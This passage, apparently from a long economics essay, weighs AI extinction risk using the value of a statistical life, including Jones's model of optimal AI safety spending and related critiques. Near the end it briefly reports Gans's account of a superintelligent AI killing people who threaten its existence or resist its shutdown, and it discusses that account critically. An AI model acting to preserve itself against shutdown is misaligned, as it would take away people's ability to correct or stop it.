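Higher risk aversion still makes the planner more cautious, but the top and bottom rows now differ by a factor of eight instead of tens of thousands. Willingness to pay depends much less on the constant. With the corrected constant and η = 1.5, people in cornucopia would still give up 92% of consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk.

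Time preference matters most when the danger is distant. Raising it from 3% to 5% cuts willingness to pay from 92% to 27% for extinction a century away, but only from 87.5% to 81% for the immediate risk. The right rate is hard to determine from observation. Macroeconomic models use around 5%, but in experiments people discount money and health by about 33% a year on average, a rate that would give extinction in a hundred years almost no weight.

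Extinction risk is a reason to discount future benefits. If humanity has a constant chance M of ending each year, a benefit t years away arrives with probability (1 − M)^t. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares this risk with the ordinary risk of dying. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between the two. For someone who cares about descendants, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so the whole extinction risk stays in the discount rate. The paradox is that people who come to believe extinction risk is high become more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it.

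Suppose utility is constant from year to year and pure time preference is 3%, so that the future is worth 1/(0.03 + M) years of utility. Cutting M from 0.1% to zero adds about 1.1 years of utility. Cutting it from 1.1% to 1% adds only about 0.6, because the remaining risk may destroy the future that the policy protects. The paradox applies to partial measures like these, but a program that removed the whole danger would be worth more the larger the danger was. The same effect reverses Martin and Pindyck's result about background risk. Other threats that would make people poorer raise the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, while other threats of extinction lower it.

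## Adding up lives when everyone could die

The running example treats everyone's death as 340 million separate deaths worth $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion, and multiplies that by one in a thousand. But the $10 million comes from people who faced risks of around 1 in 10,000 and expected their families and country to carry on without them. Critics object that the calculation applies a value for small risks to large ones, and that the total is more than a country could ever pay. Governments also don't spend as if they accepted this valuation.

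### From small risks to large ones

The utility function from the previous section shows how quickly multiplication goes wrong. Set risk aversion at 2, so that utility is −1/C, where C is now everything a person will consume in the rest of their life. Marginal utility is 1/C². The $10 million VSL is about 4.5C for the average American, so dying costs that person 4.5C × 1/C² = 4.5/C units of utility, and removing a risk p of death is worth 4.5p/C. If they give up a share x of their consumption to pay for it, they lose 1/[(1 − x)C] − 1/C. The most they would pay makes the gain and the loss equal:

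x = 4.5p / (1 + 4.5p)

Simple multiplication gives 4.5p, without the denominator. The shares below are of remaining lifetime consumption:

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | What a person would pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.45% | $10,000 |
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.3% | $96,000 |
| 10% | 45% | 31% | $690,000 |
| 50% | 225% | 69% | $1.5 million |
| 100% | 450% | 82% | $1.8 million |

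Multiplying the VSL by the risk works well for small risks, overstating willingness to pay by less than 10% until the risk reaches about 2%. Correcting for this takes only $15 billion off the $3.4 trillion in the running example, and it lowers Jones's figure for a 1% risk from $100,000 to $96,000, a much smaller change than switching from one agency's VSL to another's. The overstatement grows to nearly 50% at a 10% risk, and at certainty the result is 5.5 times willingness to pay. For a 5% chance of extinction, willingness to pay in the United States is about $139 trillion, compared with the $170 trillion calculated as expected damage.

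In other models, willingness to pay levels off more sharply as the risk of death grows. In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021) estimate that a person would pay at most $251,000 to escape certain, immediate death, a twentieth of the $4.98 million VSL that the same model produces. This is close to the $300,000 they calculate for a person's future earnings, since somebody at gunpoint can offer only what they would otherwise have spent above subsistence. In a 2018 draft, Hugonnier and colleagues conclude that the VSL suits policies that slightly change the risk for large populations, but is the wrong tool for wrongful-death suits or terminal care. By that standard, the VSL would suit a policy that lowers everyone's risk by one in a thousand.

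In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call this the high-payment effect. The more a person has already paid for safety, the harder it is to give up each further dollar. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death, but one person facing the whole 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

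They also describe the "dead-anyway" effect, which works the other way. Someone who will probably die anyway has little use for money, which is why the VSL formula includes the factor (1 − p). In Russian roulette, a rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, although people tend to feel the opposite. In the running example, if money is worth nothing to the dead, a person would pay $10,000 to cut the risk of extinction from 0.1% to zero, about $11,000 to cut it from 10% to 9.9%, and nearly $20,000 to cut it from 50% to 49.9%.

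Pratt and Zeckhauser want governments to remove the dead-anyway effect from their calculations, because most of the taxpayers who fund a desperate patient's treatment will survive and still value the money. This reasoning makes sense for medical treatment but not for extinction, where taxpayers face the same risk as everyone else and have no heirs who would outlive them.

### Paying for safety and being paid to accept danger

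Willingness to pay can't exceed what a person has. The compensation that the same person would demand to accept a risk has no such limit. With the same assumptions, and again with money worthless to the dead, the extra consumption y that makes up for a risk p satisfies

1 / (1 + y) = 1 − 4.5p / (1 − p)

For a 1% risk, y is 4.8% of lifetime consumption, close to the 4.3% that the person would pay to remove the risk. For a 10% risk, y is 100% of lifetime consumption, or $2.2 million, about three times what they would pay. Above 18%, no amount is enough, because utility has a ceiling at a risk aversion of 2 and even unlimited money would make the person's life only 22% better. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so some sum is always enough, but for a 50% risk that sum is 89 times everything the person would otherwise have consumed.

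The choice between the two measures depends on who has the right to decide. Willingness to pay is the right measure if people have to buy their safety, and the compensation they would demand is the right one if a company needs their permission to endanger them. Nobody asked the public's permission to develop AI that might kill them, which is a strong argument for using the compensation measure. For a risk of one in a thousand, the choice hardly matters, because the two figures differ by about $100 per person. At a 10% risk, the compensation figure is three times the other. At 20%, with these assumptions, no corrective tax would be high enough, which amounts to a case for a ban.

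### A total larger than the country's wealth

The $3.4 quadrillion total is about 118 years of US output, and 4.5 times everything that living Americans will consume before they die. Martin and Pindyck note that multiplying a VSL by a whole population can easily give a total above the present value of the next 40 years of GDP. Some readers think totals this large refute the method. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and an article in Mises Daily called the estimate perhaps the "greatest unintentional reductio ad absurdum" of his school of economics.

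The total would be absurd as a bill. To avoid certain extinction, Americans in the model above would give up 82% of their consumption for the rest of their lives, or roughly $620 trillion, and they couldn't pay it in advance because most of it doesn't exist yet.

The total makes sense as a conversion rate, for the same reason that one person's VSL can exceed their wealth. It means that cutting the risk by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion, or $10 per American, which they can easily afford. The total can also reasonably exceed GDP, because GDP measures what people pay for goods, not how much they would give up to be alive to enjoy them.

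An infinite total would be useless, though. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) shows this with a physics paper that found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" that a particle collider would create a planet-eating black hole. If the loss is infinite, Johnson sets the cost of the risk at zero when "no risk" means a probability of zero, but the cost is infinite when it means one in a trillion. The economist William Nordhaus raised a similar objection to Weitzman's argument about climate catastrophe. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* recounts how Nordhaus showed that Weitzman's theorem implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each would justify paying only $800,000 to avoid the same risk.

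### What asteroid spending implies

Another way to test the sum is to look at what governments spend on a real threat of extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, does this for asteroids. An asteroid large enough to threaten civilization strikes with a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year. One that could destroy a city is much more common, at 1 in 20,000, but has only a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together they give a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid destroys the country or a substantial part of it. Chevalier guesses that NASA's planetary defense program, which deflected a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test, has halved that risk. The rest is arithmetic:

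- Reduction in risk over ten years: 1.2 in a million × 10 = 1.2 in 100,000.
- Expected American deaths prevented: 340 million × 0.000012 = about 4,100.
- Cost, on a generous estimate: $3 billion.
- Implied value per life: about $0.75 million.

This is a tenth of Chevalier's $7.5 million benchmark. At $0.75 million per life, the policy in the running example would be worth $255 billion instead of $3.4 trillion. Chevalier finds a similar gap in Europe, where spending per person and VSL estimates are both about half those in the United States.

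The $0.75 million is rough. About two-fifths of the risk comes from city-sized strikes, but the calculation treats every strike as killing all 340 million Americans. Leaving those strikes out raises the implied value to $1.2 million. The assumed halving of the risk is a bigger source of doubt. NASA's test moved an asteroid of the city-destroying size, and if the same technique would fail against a much larger one, most of the $3 billion bought little protection against extinction and the implied value per life is higher. On the other hand, Chevalier treats the halving as permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting fifty years, and ignoring upkeep, would lower the figure to $150,000. She also assumes that each dollar removes as much risk as the one before. If the first dollars removed more risk than the last, the last ones imply a higher value.

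Posner had earlier used the same kind of arithmetic, but he took the value of life as given and calculated what probability would justify current spending. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, describes the asteroid case. Spending was about $4 million a year against a strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion. That spending would be about right if the yearly probability were 1 in 800 million, but the estimated probability was 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world was spending too little. Parson objects that the method ignores how much risk the money removes. Chevalier avoids this problem by estimating the reduction. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* adds that Posner counted only budgets aimed directly at each threat. For bioterrorism, he left out intelligence work and general medical research, which also protect people.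 This is less of a problem for asteroids, because little else that governments buy would stop one.

Posner treated low spending as a mistake, but Chevalier leaves open whether it is a mistake or a preference. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case the $10 million is too high. Or they may care a great deal but have no intuitive sense of a risk of a few in a million, in which case their spending is weak evidence of how they value lives.

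The evidence favors the second reading. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults put asteroid defense at the top of NASA's priorities, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that they think humanity needs to prevent its own extinction. Neither survey asked anyone to pay, and it is easy to voice concern. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of nearby objects wider than 140 meters by 2020, but at first it gave the project almost no money.

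Much evidence besides the Ontario survey suggests that people handle small probabilities badly. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, cite a review of 405 VSL studies in which fewer than a fifth found that willingness to pay varied at all with the size of the risk reduction. People who would pay the same to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk as a 1 in 100,000 risk can't be expected to judge how much to spend on asteroid defense.

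Low spending on asteroids is also a poor guide to what people would pay to reduce AI risk. Jones's 1% AI risk over two decades is hundreds of times the asteroid risk over the same period. People also react to more than the size of a risk. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing Mortality Risk in the Time of COVID-19*, argues that the VSL is plausibly higher for risks that are dreaded, catastrophic and ambiguous, and AI risk is all three. The Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Valuing COVID Mortality Risks* describes a study in Taiwan during the 2003 SARS outbreak in which people valued protection from SARS well above what existing VSL estimates implied.

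### The particle-collider dispute

Posner tried to build people's neglect of tiny risks into the value of life. His test case was a collider that began running in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter on contact, shrinking the Earth to a sphere about 100 meters across. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely.

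Posner accepted a VSL of about $5 million for ordinary risks but cut it to $50,000 for risks below one in a million. Six billion people at $50,000 each came to $300 trillion, which he doubled as a crude allowance for future generations. After discounting, he put the loss at $500 trillion. He assumed a probability of 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, which gave an expected loss of $500 million. The collider cost $1.7 billion and he estimated its benefits at $2.1 billion, so including the expected loss turned a net gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

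Parson rejects all three of Posner's reasons for the cut. First, Posner noted that studies of the VSL don't cover such small risks. That is true, but at $5 million per life a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, which researchers could hardly measure, so the missing data isn't evidence for a lower value. Second, he said that people ignore tiny risks, but they tend to overestimate the ones they dread or can't control. Third, he argued that since the rate changes at large risks, it might change at tiny ones too. In standard models, however, the rate settles at a constant for risks below about one in a thousand. The formula earlier in this section behaves this way, because as p shrinks the denominator approaches 1 and each unit of risk is worth the full 4.5.

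The cut also leads to strange results. Posner valued the loss from an asteroid that kills everyone at $600 trillion, but the loss from a smaller one that kills a quarter of humanity at $3 quadrillion, because the smaller strike has a probability above one in a million, so its victims count at $2 million each. A regulator could also make a good policy look far less valuable by splitting it up. Suppose the policy in the running example consists of 2,000 safety tests, each of which lowers the risk of extinction by one in two million. Together they are worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life, but they add up to only $34 billion if each is valued separately, because each life then counts at $100,000.

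Johnson rejects the cut because "Dead is dead." He argues that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, and that people are irrational to pay less per unit of risk when the risk is tiny. He is right about tiny risks, since paying $5 doesn't make anyone poor, but his argument doesn't extend to large risks, where people rationally pay less per unit because the payments make them poor. Using $5 million for each of six billion people, he puts the loss at $30 quadrillion before counting future generations.

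He also argues that the exercise is too fragile to be useful. By raising the collider's yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life to $35,000, he turns Posner's $100 million loss into a $1.1 billion gain. Most of that swing comes from the benefits, which Posner admitted he plucked "out of the air". The reversal also depends on Posner's low value of life, which makes the expected loss about as small as the benefits. If extinction is valued as a $30 quadrillion loss, Posner's probability gives an expected loss of $30 billion, and no reasonable change to the benefits would justify the collider.

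The probability is a different matter. Research teams at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, calculated upper bounds on the risk that ranged very widely. Over ten years, without discounting, they give these expected losses:

| Yearly probability | Loss of $600 trillion (Posner) | Loss of $30 quadrillion (Johnson) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (Brookhaven, highest) | $120 billion | $6 trillion |
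| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven, main) | $12 billion | $600 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $600 million | $30 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | $12 million | $600 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (Brookhaven, lowest) | $12,000 | $600,000 |

The answer varies by a factor of 50 with the value placed on a life, but by a factor of ten million with the probability of disaster. Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis sheds little light on the case. That is fair for the collider, but estimates for AI vary less, at least among the medians of expert panels. The 2026 panel's estimates for a catastrophe by 2050 differ only fivefold between slow and rapid progress.

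## How much spending on AI safety the value of life justifies

How much to spend on AI safety depends on both the value of reducing extinction risk and how much the spending would reduce it. Jones combines the two in the estimate that other economists have mainly responded to. He concludes that if Americans care only about their own lives, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

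### The Covid comparison

Jones starts from Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of around 0.3%. People cut back so sharply on economic activity that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If that was a sensible response to a 0.3% risk, a 1% risk of extinction should justify spending at least as much.

Jones admits that the comparison is only suggestive. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% also counts people who died despite the sacrifice, so it doesn't measure the risk that the sacrifice removed. Larger economic losses didn't reliably mean fewer deaths, either. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones found that New York City, Lombardy, Madrid and the United Kingdom had both high death rates and large economic losses. Chevalier points out that people who stayed home mostly protected themselves, and that a government could vaccinate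 its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevents extinction also protects every other country.

A better benchmark is what people would have paid to avoid the deaths. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, estimate it with a simple product:

share of one year's consumption ≈ mortality rate × value of a life-year × years lost per victim

"Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths" values a life-year at six years' consumption and estimates that the average victim had 14.5 years left. At a mortality rate of 0.44%, avoiding the deaths would be worth 0.0044 × 6 × 14.5, or 38% of a year's consumption. Because each further cut in consumption hurts more, the share people would give up is lower, at 28%, which Jones's later paper restates as 28% of GDP. At a mortality rate of 0.81%, an early projection for an uncontrolled epidemic, the share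 is 41%.

Extinction would kill people of every age, who have about 40 years left to live on average. For a 1% risk, the same formula gives 240% of a year's consumption, or 71% after the same correction. These figures are what it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do. Jones's model also accounts for how much each dollar spent reduces the risk.

### The model

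The model has one period of danger. People have income y, spend x of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V in utility, and β discounts V for the delay. People choose x to maximize

u(y − x) + [1 − p(x)] · βV

At the best choice, the utility lost by giving up one more dollar equals the utility gained from the added safety:

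u′(c) = −p′(x) · βV

To turn this into a share of income, multiply both sides by x and divide by u′(c) · c. Let E stand for −p′(x) · x / p(x), the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Then

x / c = E × p(x) × βV / [u′(c) · c]

So the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three factors: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of the rest of one's life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a low number on each. The value of life is 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000), the risk is 1%, and E is 0.01, which means that doubling safety spending would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.993%. The result is

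0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

For the full model, Jones needs to know how the risk responds to any amount of spending. If n is total spending measured in years of GDP, his risk function comes to

p = p₀ × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − k)^n]

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, m is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and k is the fraction of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, p₀ is 1% and m and k are both one half. Jones wrote in slides from August 2025 that spending an entire year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

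Jones assumes that the danger arrives in ten years. Someone who is 40 today will then have 30 years left to live instead of 40, so he lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. He also discounts it by 1% a year, which makes it equal to about 120 years of consumption. He sets risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

### What the model recommends

At the baseline, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time:

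| Assumption | Spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
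| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The recommended amount of spending is lower than at the baseline if spending works badly, because there is less reason to spend. It is also lower if spending works very well, because a smaller budget achieves most of the possible risk reduction.

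The last row adds the welfare of a future population the same size as today's. Jones values each of those lives twice as much as a present-day American's remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. This assumption is modest, as he says, because it counts only one future generation and ignores the possibility that AI makes those people richer or longer-lived.

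Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random, with equal probability, from a range. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, k from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the delay from 5 to 20 years. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%, and letting the initial risk range up to 10% raised it to 20.7%.

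The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending 1% of GDP is right. In his simulations, he assumes that money is as likely to be able to remove 90% of the risk as 10%, and no evidence supports that.

Zero is the right amount when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones's approximate condition for this is

k × (years of spending) × (willingness to pay to remove the removable risk) < 1

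with willingness to pay measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If k or m were a fifth as large, it would be 0.6, and the best budget would be nothing.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, would cost each American about $134,000 (0.158 × $85,000 × 10). It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. People would pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them, so this value of life doesn't justify the baseline spending.

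The cause is a mismatch of units. The model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending, but the sacrifice from only one year of lower consumption. Jones gets this right in his introduction, where he spreads willingness to pay over one or two decades. In the condition for zero spending, the factor of 10 should drop out, which leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The first year's worth of GDP then buys safety worth about a third of a year's GDP.

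Charging people for all ten years, while keeping Jones's other assumptions, reduces optimal spending at the baseline to zero. It is also zero, or very close to it, in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5% of GDP. In the random simulation, roughly 85% of the runs would give zero, up from 33%. The back-of-the-envelope 1.8% becomes 1.8% of a single year's consumption, or 0.18% a year over a decade. Applying that rate to GDP, as Jones does, gives around $55 billion a year.

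The model still justifies large budgets if the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%, and a risk of about 2.6% justifies spending 1% of GDP. A 5% risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers (which also covered disempowerment), justifies about 8% of GDP. A 10% risk justifies 15.8%, the same share that Jones reports for a 1% risk. Raising the VSL to the $14 million that US agencies now use lowers the threshold for spending anything from 2.4% to 1.7%.

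Jones's claim that spending 1% of GDP is easy to justify holds only if the risk is well above 1% or the spending works better than his baseline assumes. It could work better, because he had no data on which to base that assumption.

### How much safety a dollar buys

A budget of 1% of GDP for ten years comes to about $3.1 trillion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, as in the running example, is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans now alive. The budget is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the risk by at least about nine in ten thousand. Under Jones's baseline risk function, the budget would lower the risk by only about three in ten thousand, and lowering it by one in a thousand would cost more than $9 trillion.

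No study measures the true figure. Jones defends E = 0.01 by saying that it "seems plausible", and Lashkari marked it with two question marks in his slides on the paper. The choice matters even more at low levels of spending than at high ones. Suppose the country now spends $300 million a year on AI safety and doubles that for a decade, at an extra cost of $3 billion:

- If E is always 0.01, a 1% risk falls by about seven in 100,000, which is worth $235 billion.
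- With Jones's baseline risk function, it falls by about four in 10 million, which is worth $1.2 billion.

Both assumptions come from the same paper, and they differ by a factor of almost 200. Under the first, early dollars reduce risk far more than later ones, while under the second, the first billion dollars reduces it about as much as the hundredth billion. The first pattern is more common, since people usually start with the cheapest measures that work, but a constant E probably exaggerates it. Taken literally, a constant E makes the first dollar infinitely effective, so the right budget could never be zero.

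Asteroid defense is an encouraging precedent. In the calculation from the previous section, Chevalier guessed that about $3 billion had halved the risk from asteroids. In Jones's baseline, the same amount would remove less than 0.01% of the risk from AI. But astronomers understand the threat from asteroids and engineers have tested a way to deflect them, while Chevalier stresses that methods for reducing AI risk are much less well defined.

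Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is expert opinion, and it concerns policies more than budgets. In both the MIT survey and the AI Futures Project's worked example, countermeasures lower the risk by a lot, in the second case by 35 percentage points. If reductions that large were realistic, they would be worth far more than even several percent of GDP. But neither source estimates the cost of its countermeasures or tests them.

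Experts also disagree about which problem the money would have to fix. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints a debate in which the economist Daron Acemoglu asks whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", meaning systems with impressive capabilities but without general, well-adapted intelligence. He argues that the right policies depend on the answer. Spending a lot on research into the wrong problem could leave the risk almost unchanged.

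### Current spending and room for more

Everyone in this debate agrees that actual spending is tiny by comparison. A forum post from October 2025, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold. That implies spending of less than about $310 million a year if the target is 1% of GDP, or less than about $2.5 billion if it is the 8.1% average from Jones's simulations. Any total is uncertain because safety work overlaps with ordinary product development. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

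Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", a claim that is easier to defend than 1% of GDP. An extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by three in 10 million. Under the baseline risk function, however, it lowers the chance by only about one in 10 million, which works out to $24 million per expected American life saved and is too little to justify the spending. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept asteroid defense in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

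Research alone could not quickly use $310 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher, including computing, that would pay for 310,000 people, most of whom would first need training, and in the model they have only a decade. Some protective measures could use more money sooner. One of Jones's two routes to extinction is a virus designed with AI's help, and vaccine factories and stockpiles of protective equipment would defend against that even if nobody solves the technical problem of controlling AI. By Lashkari's estimates, Jones's minimum would have matched either US spending on climate change, at 0.6–1.2% of GDP, or all investment in AI, at about 1% in 2025.

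In his August 2025 slides, Jones called spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". He still didn't know which strategies work, and asked whether developers should slow down while they do safety research or concentrate on narrow AI for uses such as medicine. Slowing down can "spend" almost any amount, because the cost is the output society forgoes, as during Covid. It also violates the model's assumption that safety spending leaves income from AI unchanged. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development.

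AI safety spending can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. A comment on the forum post cites an estimate that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates aid programs, save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million VSL. To save as many expected lives worldwide as those charities would with the same money, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by about two in 100,000. That is roughly 80 times the reduction needed to justify the spending when the United States counts only its own residents.

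### Airbags, lost trillions and the case against worrying

The economist Justin Wolfers brought Jones's estimate to a wider audience in a September 2026 newsletter post, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers, 2026) restates the post's argument. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, and few people consider the money wasted just because most drivers never crash. Wolfers suggests treating AI safety the same way and cites Jones in support of spending 1% of GDP on it, or more than $300 billion a year.

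The analogy is a good explanation of why people should pay to reduce a risk that will probably never materialize, but it leaves out effectiveness, which for airbags is known from decades of crashes. Airbags save a life for $1.2 million. To match that, $300 billion of AI safety spending would have to prevent 250,000 expected American deaths, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about seven in ten thousand every year. To break even at $10 million per life, it would have to lower the chance by about nine in 100,000 a year.

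A reader of the first post asked whether guardrails might badly damage an economy that has bet so heavily on AI. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), Wolfers replies that the country should get more comfortable with losing that bet. He argues that the investment amounts to a year or two of GDP growth. Losing those trillions would be minor compared with the gains and losses from very powerful AI, which he puts at quadrillions or quintillions of dollars (a quintillion is a million trillion).

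He is right about the size of the stakes, since the deaths of all Americans would come to $3.4 quadrillion. But a slowdown changes only the probability of that loss, so giving up $3 trillion is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least nine in ten thousand. The quadrillions in benefits from AI should likewise be weighted by how much a slowdown changes the probability of getting them.

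In *i think we will be ok*, Gans writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. But he also sees that value as a reason for optimism. In the standard story, as he tells it, a superintelligent AI kills people because they threaten its existence. He argues that people have no reason to threaten something so useful, so the AI has no reason to kill them.

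The argument covers only one motive, but an AI could also cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or because a person told it to. People may also want to shut down a useful system once it starts doing harm. Gans accepts part of this, since he wants more attention paid to malicious people using AI, which he expects to be a danger before superintelligence arrives. Jones's estimate covers that danger too, so Gans's doubts about superintelligence lower the risk used in the formula but don't remove it.

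His point about the remedy is harder to answer. If slowing down is the only thing that works, the main drawback is that people would get the benefits of AI later or never, and Jones's model doesn't include that loss.

Chevalier also objects that Jones never says who would do the spending. If the United States pays for safety research, other countries can benefit for free. If it slows its own companies instead, a poorer country that needs the income from AI more may speed up and bring back some of the risk that Americans paid to remove.

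## Weighing extinction risk against what AI could give

A 1% risk of extinction amounts to $34 trillion in expected damage to Americans now alive, but that figure alone doesn't justify stopping or taxing AI. AI may also make people richer and cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. If those gains are worth more than $34 trillion, people are better off taking the risk.

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers how large a risk would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones summarizes the answer as up to 33% if utility is logarithmic, but 2% or less if risk aversion is 2 or 3.

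### The cutoff risk

Let U₀ be the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value with AI if nothing goes wrong, with extinction counting as zero. Developing AI at a risk δ is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

The working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets today's consumption at 1 and values a year of life at six years' consumption. With risk aversion of 2, utility is then 7 − 1/c. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half of it for ordinary deaths. A constant 7 is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The 1/c term shrinks as people get richer, so the growth rate is added to its discount rate:

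- Without AI (2% growth): U₀ = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.
- With AI (10% growth): U₁ = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.
- Cutoff: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Growing five times as fast makes the future only 5% more valuable. Jones's other cutoffs come from the same formula:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
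| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 33% comes from a simpler version, in which society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, the ratio of growth to risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. With risk aversion of 2, it takes 4.5 years and the cumulative risk is 4%, so "2% or less" fits only a risk aversion of 3. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5 years' consumption, so society should never turn the AI on.

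This version also assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper for an effective altruist audience, adding 2% growth without AI and spreading the risk over time. In the nearly logarithmic case, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

### Why a ceiling on utility matters

With risk aversion of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would provide half of that improvement anyway, once discounting is included, so instant, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Under logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking in exchange for unlimited consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

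The evidence doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling. Estimates of risk aversion based on the VSL imply that there isn't, while those based on financial markets imply that there is. Both come from people with incomes in today's range, so they are weak evidence about life at 55 times today's consumption.

The cutoff also depends on how rich people already are. At a risk aversion of 2, somebody with half the average consumption should accept up to a 10% risk for the same growth, and somebody with twice the average only a 2.4% risk. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from the gamble. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are simply less risk-averse than other people.

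### Deaths that AI might prevent

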